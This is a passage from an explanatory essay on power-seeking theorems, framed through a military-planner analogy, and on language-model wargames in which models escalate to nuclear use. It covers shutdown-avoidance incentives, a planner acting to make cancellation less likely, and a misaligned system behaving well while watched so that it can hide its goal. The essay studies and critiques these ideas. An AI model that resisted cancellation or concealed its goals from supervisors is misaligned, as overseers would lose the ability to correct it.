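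If the staff gets only two tries, it finds the best ending with probability 7/16, and holding is more likely than not in all 24 arrangements. Poor search strengthens the tendency here because a staff that searches poorly picks endings almost at random, and three of the four endings require holding.

A planner's tendencies depend on whether it chooses by its next action or by the eventual outcome. A commander who tosses a coin between "commit" and "hold" has no tendency either way. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. They also give a harder example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the player has five possible first moves, and only climbing down a ladder avoids death. A program that chooses by the reward attached to the first move will usually pick one of the other four and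 die. A program that chooses by what is on the screen after 1,000 steps will usually climb down, because many more screens are possible for a player who survives. The theorem covers both programs and predicts opposite behaviour. A military planner that scores its next order could likewise behave very differently from one that scores the end of the campaign.

Some planners are not retargetable at all, either because they always commit whatever the rewards or because they are too weak to find the alternatives. DQN, an early program that learned video games from the screen, cannot get out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward can make it leave. Go-Explore, a later program, explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will usually be more retargetable, and that the planners they produce will therefore seek power more often.

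The second condition brings back the problem of narrow war aims, because dropping optimality does not widen the set of orders headquarters might give. If headquarters would only name the bridge or the town, $n$ falls to 1 and the guarantee is an even split. If it would only name the bridge, the commander is not retargetable within the set of possible orders.

### Goals that training leaves open

Training narrows an agent's possible goals but usually leaves more than one. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's action in every training state is the best available. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and each is equally likely.

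Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both getting the coin and reaching the end fit that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. An AI military planner could go wrong in the same way if, in every training exercise, the town it was ordered to hold also had the railway station. Both "hold the town named in the order" and "hold the station" would fit that training.

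The theorem concerns an agent in a new state, where one action leads for certain to shutdown. From there the agent can't reach any state it visited in training. Exchanging rewards among the new states therefore leaves its behaviour in training unchanged, and the altered goal stays in the set. Suppose shutdown is optimal under some goal. If the agent could instead return again and again to some other state, the shutdown state must have the higher reward of the two. Exchanging the two rewards makes staying on better. With $n$ such states to return to, at least

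$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the compatible goals that favour one side or the other favour avoiding shutdown. Nine states give 90 per cent.

The proof also requires a high discount rate and rewards that are never negative, and it counts the reward for shutdown once, whereas Turner and colleagues let an agent collect the reward of a terminal state forever. These details can change the result. Suppose the discount rate is 0.99 and the planner can either shut down or stay at a single post. Staying is worth 100 times the post's reward, while shutting down is worth the shutdown reward once. If both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is better with probability 1/200. If both are uniform between −1 and 0, as they might be for a planner that loses points for casualties, staying incurs the equivalent of 100 penalties instead of one, so it is better with probability 1/200. Under the convention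 of Turner and colleagues, both probabilities would be 1/2.

The equal weighting of goals is harder to defend. The proof counts goals that assign arbitrary rewards to the unvisited states, whereas the CoinRun agent learned a goal closely related to the intended one, which had always coincided with it in training. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that it replaces one idealisation with another. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of a goal among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed.

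Training could also favour some goals over others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that a system with a misaligned goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad conduct. The high reward it earned would then reinforce the misaligned goal. This reason to expect power-seeking goals doesn't depend on how many such goals there are. But the system would already need a goal that extends beyond training, and enough understanding of its situation to hide that goal.

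### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to his online post explaining the original theorems. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His main reason was that the post misrepresents reward. He wrote that real policies aren't optimal and that reward functions aren't goals. Training usually uses reward to calculate how to change the network.

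Suppose a developer gives a planner a reward of 1 after each exercise in which it holds the bridge to the end. The training program then makes the moves that preceded the reward more likely in similar positions. The trained planner may have holding the bridge as its goal, or it may only have learned a habit of committing its reserve at dusk. It receives no rewards after training, so swapping the rewards for the bridge and the town on paper does not change this planner. The developer would have to train another one to see the effect.

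The 2023 warning recommended the retargetability paper as more realistic. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner dismissed that paper too, listing both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretting the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems. He draws on an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about neural networks trained to add four-digit numbers. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more get new sums wrong than get them right. If training picked among these functions at random, almost every network would fail on new sums, but trained networks do generalise. The number of functions with some property therefore doesn't show what training will produce.

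This is a serious problem for the uniform choice in Krakovna and Kramar's model, and it adds to Thorstad's objection that permutations of a goal may not have been real possibilities, but it doesn't show that trained planners are safe. In his essay, Turner mostly disputes the idea that language models will develop hidden schemes without anybody training them to pursue goals. He still worries about people who build agents out of such models and instruct them to complete large projects, and about misuse by states. Both worries apply to military planning, since a campaign is a large project and a state would give the instructions. Turner has also suggested that the theorems may be informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan, as distinct from the reward in training.

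Clark tries to reach the shutdown conclusion without counting goals. If a planner would hold the bridge with probability 0.8 when left alone, and headquarters has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling the operation first, the probability drops to 0.72. The same risk lowers the chance of achieving any goal that takes time, so the planner has some reason to make cancellation less likely. The argument requires a planner that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. In war, a cancellation often reflects new information, for example that the relief column has taken another road. A planner that understood its task as helping the column would do better by obeying. Clark accepts that an agent unsure of its objective can prefer to defer, and that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

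### Orders as parameters

Most recent experiments use large language models. Developers train these models on an enormous body of text to predict how it continues, then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. A staff using one as a planner would keep the same network for every campaign, without retraining it, and write each order into the prompt, the text the model responds to. The parameter $\theta$ is then the order.

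An obedient model is retargetable through its orders. It commits the brigade when ordered to hold the bridge and keeps the brigade back when ordered to bring about any of the other endings. The theorem applies with $n = 3$, but its conclusion is harmless, since the model "seeks power" under three of the four orders only because those orders require a brigade in reserve. It would be harmful if a model kept the brigade back when ordered to hold the bridge, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

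Real models also have default behaviors. The table is for a hypothetical model that follows its order some of the time and otherwise does what it usually does.

| How the model behaves | Chance of holding when ordered to the bridge | Chance of holding under each other order | Orders that make holding more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the order | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Follows it 80% of the time, otherwise commits | 0 | 0.8 | 3 of 4 |
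| Follows it 40% of the time, otherwise commits | 0 | 0.4 | 0 of 4 |
| Follows it 40% of the time, otherwise holds | 0.6 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

In the last row, the model disobeys its order and keeps the brigade away from the bridge in six cases out of ten. A commander would have good reason to complain, but the cause is a habit, and a different habit produces the third row. An observer who saw the model only defend the town couldn't tell the first row from the last. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to keep the situation the same and change the order.

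Safety training complicates this, because a model may refuse some orders and follow others. It would probably be more willing to help defend a capital than to help lose one on purpose, so two orders that are formally mirror images may not redirect it equally well. The remaining risk comes from what orders leave out, such as an end date. The model has to fill that gap from its training, and neither the count of orders nor the retargetability theorem shows how it will.

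### The first wargames with language models

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran a wargame in which one language model played all eight countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) partly replicates the wargame and describes its design. Each country had a history and a set of objectives, and the model chose its actions from a fixed list over 14 simulated days. After each day, another call to a language model updated the state of the world. Each game began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Scores for the actions ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks or disarming to 60 for nuclear escalation. The replication ran each simulation ten times to allow for randomness in the answers.

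According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. An arms race looks like the resource gathering that Omohundro predicted. But the eight countries differed in their histories as well as their objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objectives. The score is also a poor guide to power because it measures violence. A nuclear strike gets the highest score even if retaliation leaves the attacker with nothing.

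An experimenter could easily use Rivera and colleagues' design to test the theorems by swapping two countries' objectives, leaving their histories and forces unchanged, and seeing which decisions changed.

Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. Most such experiments lack a human baseline. According to Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They were also highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed and could not properly account for differences between opponents. Any explanation that relies only on goals and options has trouble accounting for the sensitivity to framing, because a new framing may change neither.

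### Payne's nuclear crises

Since then, experimenters have used stronger models and longer games in which models play each other. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

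Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The two players chose at the same time from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each description a value of up to 1,000, which the models did not see. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons had a value of 450. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent action, and only that player knew it was an accident.

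| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Times it chose full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Two more games ended in full nuclear war when an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice from a lower level. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position.

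GPT-5.2 changed the most between conditions. The median of its highest level in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against rivals, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The samples are small, but this record is unlikely to be pure luck. If the six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, all of them would have been in games with a deadline only about 3 per cent of the time. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

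### Power-seeking or something else?

The players fought for territory, refused every concession and kept pressing when they were ahead. This might look like the behaviour described in the power-seeking literature, but they may simply have been pursuing the aim of a game won by taking territory. Every game produced a winner, usually by knockout, so the two leaders never both succeeded by settling. The experiment also did not vary the goal while keeping the scenario fixed, and it hardly specified a goal. Payne assumes that the players sought the security of their state, with power or territory as a stand-in, and remarks that the code does not make this explicit.

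The score explains much of the deadline effect too. A leader who is certain to lose on the last turn, like a planner scored only on victory, gives up nothing by ordering a nuclear strike, and could order one without any general wish for power. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. The players in Isaacs's war of attrition also change their conduct at a time fixed by the end date, but they switch from weakening the enemy to scoring.

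The prompts account for more of the behaviour. Some scenarios included a line warning a rising power that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude Sonnet 4 cited it as a reason to attack. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Payne presents Gemini as the player that used unpredictability as a strategy, but Claude also wrote about how its unpredictable reputation could be useful when it had that role. A model that acts like the leader described in its briefing is at least partly following instructions.

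Payne also points out that the training text includes a large Cold War literature in which strategists treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training on human ratings and that a deadline could overcome that restraint, but he cannot prove this without access to the details of its training. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets.

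Comparing models is informative here because they played the same game. In the alliance scenario, the game between Claude and Gemini reached a level of 850 and finished in 16 turns. GPT-5.2 against itself lasted the full 40 turns and never went above 125, although one side was slowly losing territory throughout. So the situation did not determine what these players did. A government may well consider the second result better, since the losing side gave up only some territory and no nuclear weapon was used.

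GPT-5.2's defeats also show a limit of POWER as a measure for trained planners. In its games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal, by 57 to 43 on Payne's scale, but lost every game. It would not use some of its options, and its opponents detected this. POWER assumes optimal play, so it overstates the position of a trained model that limits itself in this way.

The tournament had no human players, so Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He admits that the record is short and might reflect luck. The people who managed crises in that period knew that real cities were at risk, while the models were playing a game. It is hard to say how much of the difference in behavior this explains.

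### Changing the words and keeping the game

Two papers from August 2026 control the wording more closely. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same game in different languages. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called "oranium" by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10 each round. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys Beta and wins the game. The rounds before the tenth were the same for every model, so any difference in the tenth came from the language. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

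Translating the game doesn't change the aim or the available moves, so an optimal planner with a single best move would choose it in either language. These models' decisions therefore depended on something the theorems don't model, and associations in the training text are an obvious candidate. The game also rewards launching, because a strike wins outright and the rules don't penalize the winner for deaths, so a model that refrains is acting on a value from outside the game.

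Touchent also found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine models took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A staff that tested a planner with direct questions could therefore be misled about how it would behave in a wargame.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* extends the tests to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. It puts real states in the role of decision-maker, repeats each question with the answers in random order, and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Adding these sentences is close to what the theorems require. If the sentences stated different objectives and nothing else changed, the experiment would show which decisions most objectives have in common. Sentences that change only the tone provide a useful but different measure,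 sensitivity to wording.

### Programs trained to win

Programs trained by playing a game many times are closer to the agents in the theorems because they have a definite score, but they usually have only one. In StarCraft, a computer game of mining and war, competent players, human or program, gather minerals before building a large army. This shows that minerals help to defeat an opponent, but not that they would help with most other aims on the same map, such as holding one ridge for five minutes or saving as many units as possible.

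The difficulty is greater in Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers, because the supply centres that a player captures both support more armies and count towards victory. Programs have reached superhuman strength in versions without negotiation, according to Payne's survey of the field, but the record of a game can't show whether they capture centres as a means or as an end. In Stratego, where each side hides the ranks of its pieces, material isn't the victory condition. Even so, researchers would have to retrain a program that had learned only to win, giving it other aims, before they could say whether it preserves its pieces for most of them.

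This kind of test is easy to run on language models, because an experimenter can change the aim by changing one sentence. The experimenter could describe the commander's evening, with the bridge, the three roads and the brigade, and issue four orders that each name one ending and a fifth that leaves the ending open. The order of the options and the language should vary at random, given Touchent's result. Keeping the brigade back under the three orders that require it would show obedience. It would be more revealing if the model kept the brigade back after an order to save the bridge, and did so again when the experimenters removed any hint that reserves are valuable.

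Such a test needs many repetitions. If a model disobeyed the bridge order one time in ten, the chance of seeing no disobedience would be 35% in ten runs and 4% in thirty.
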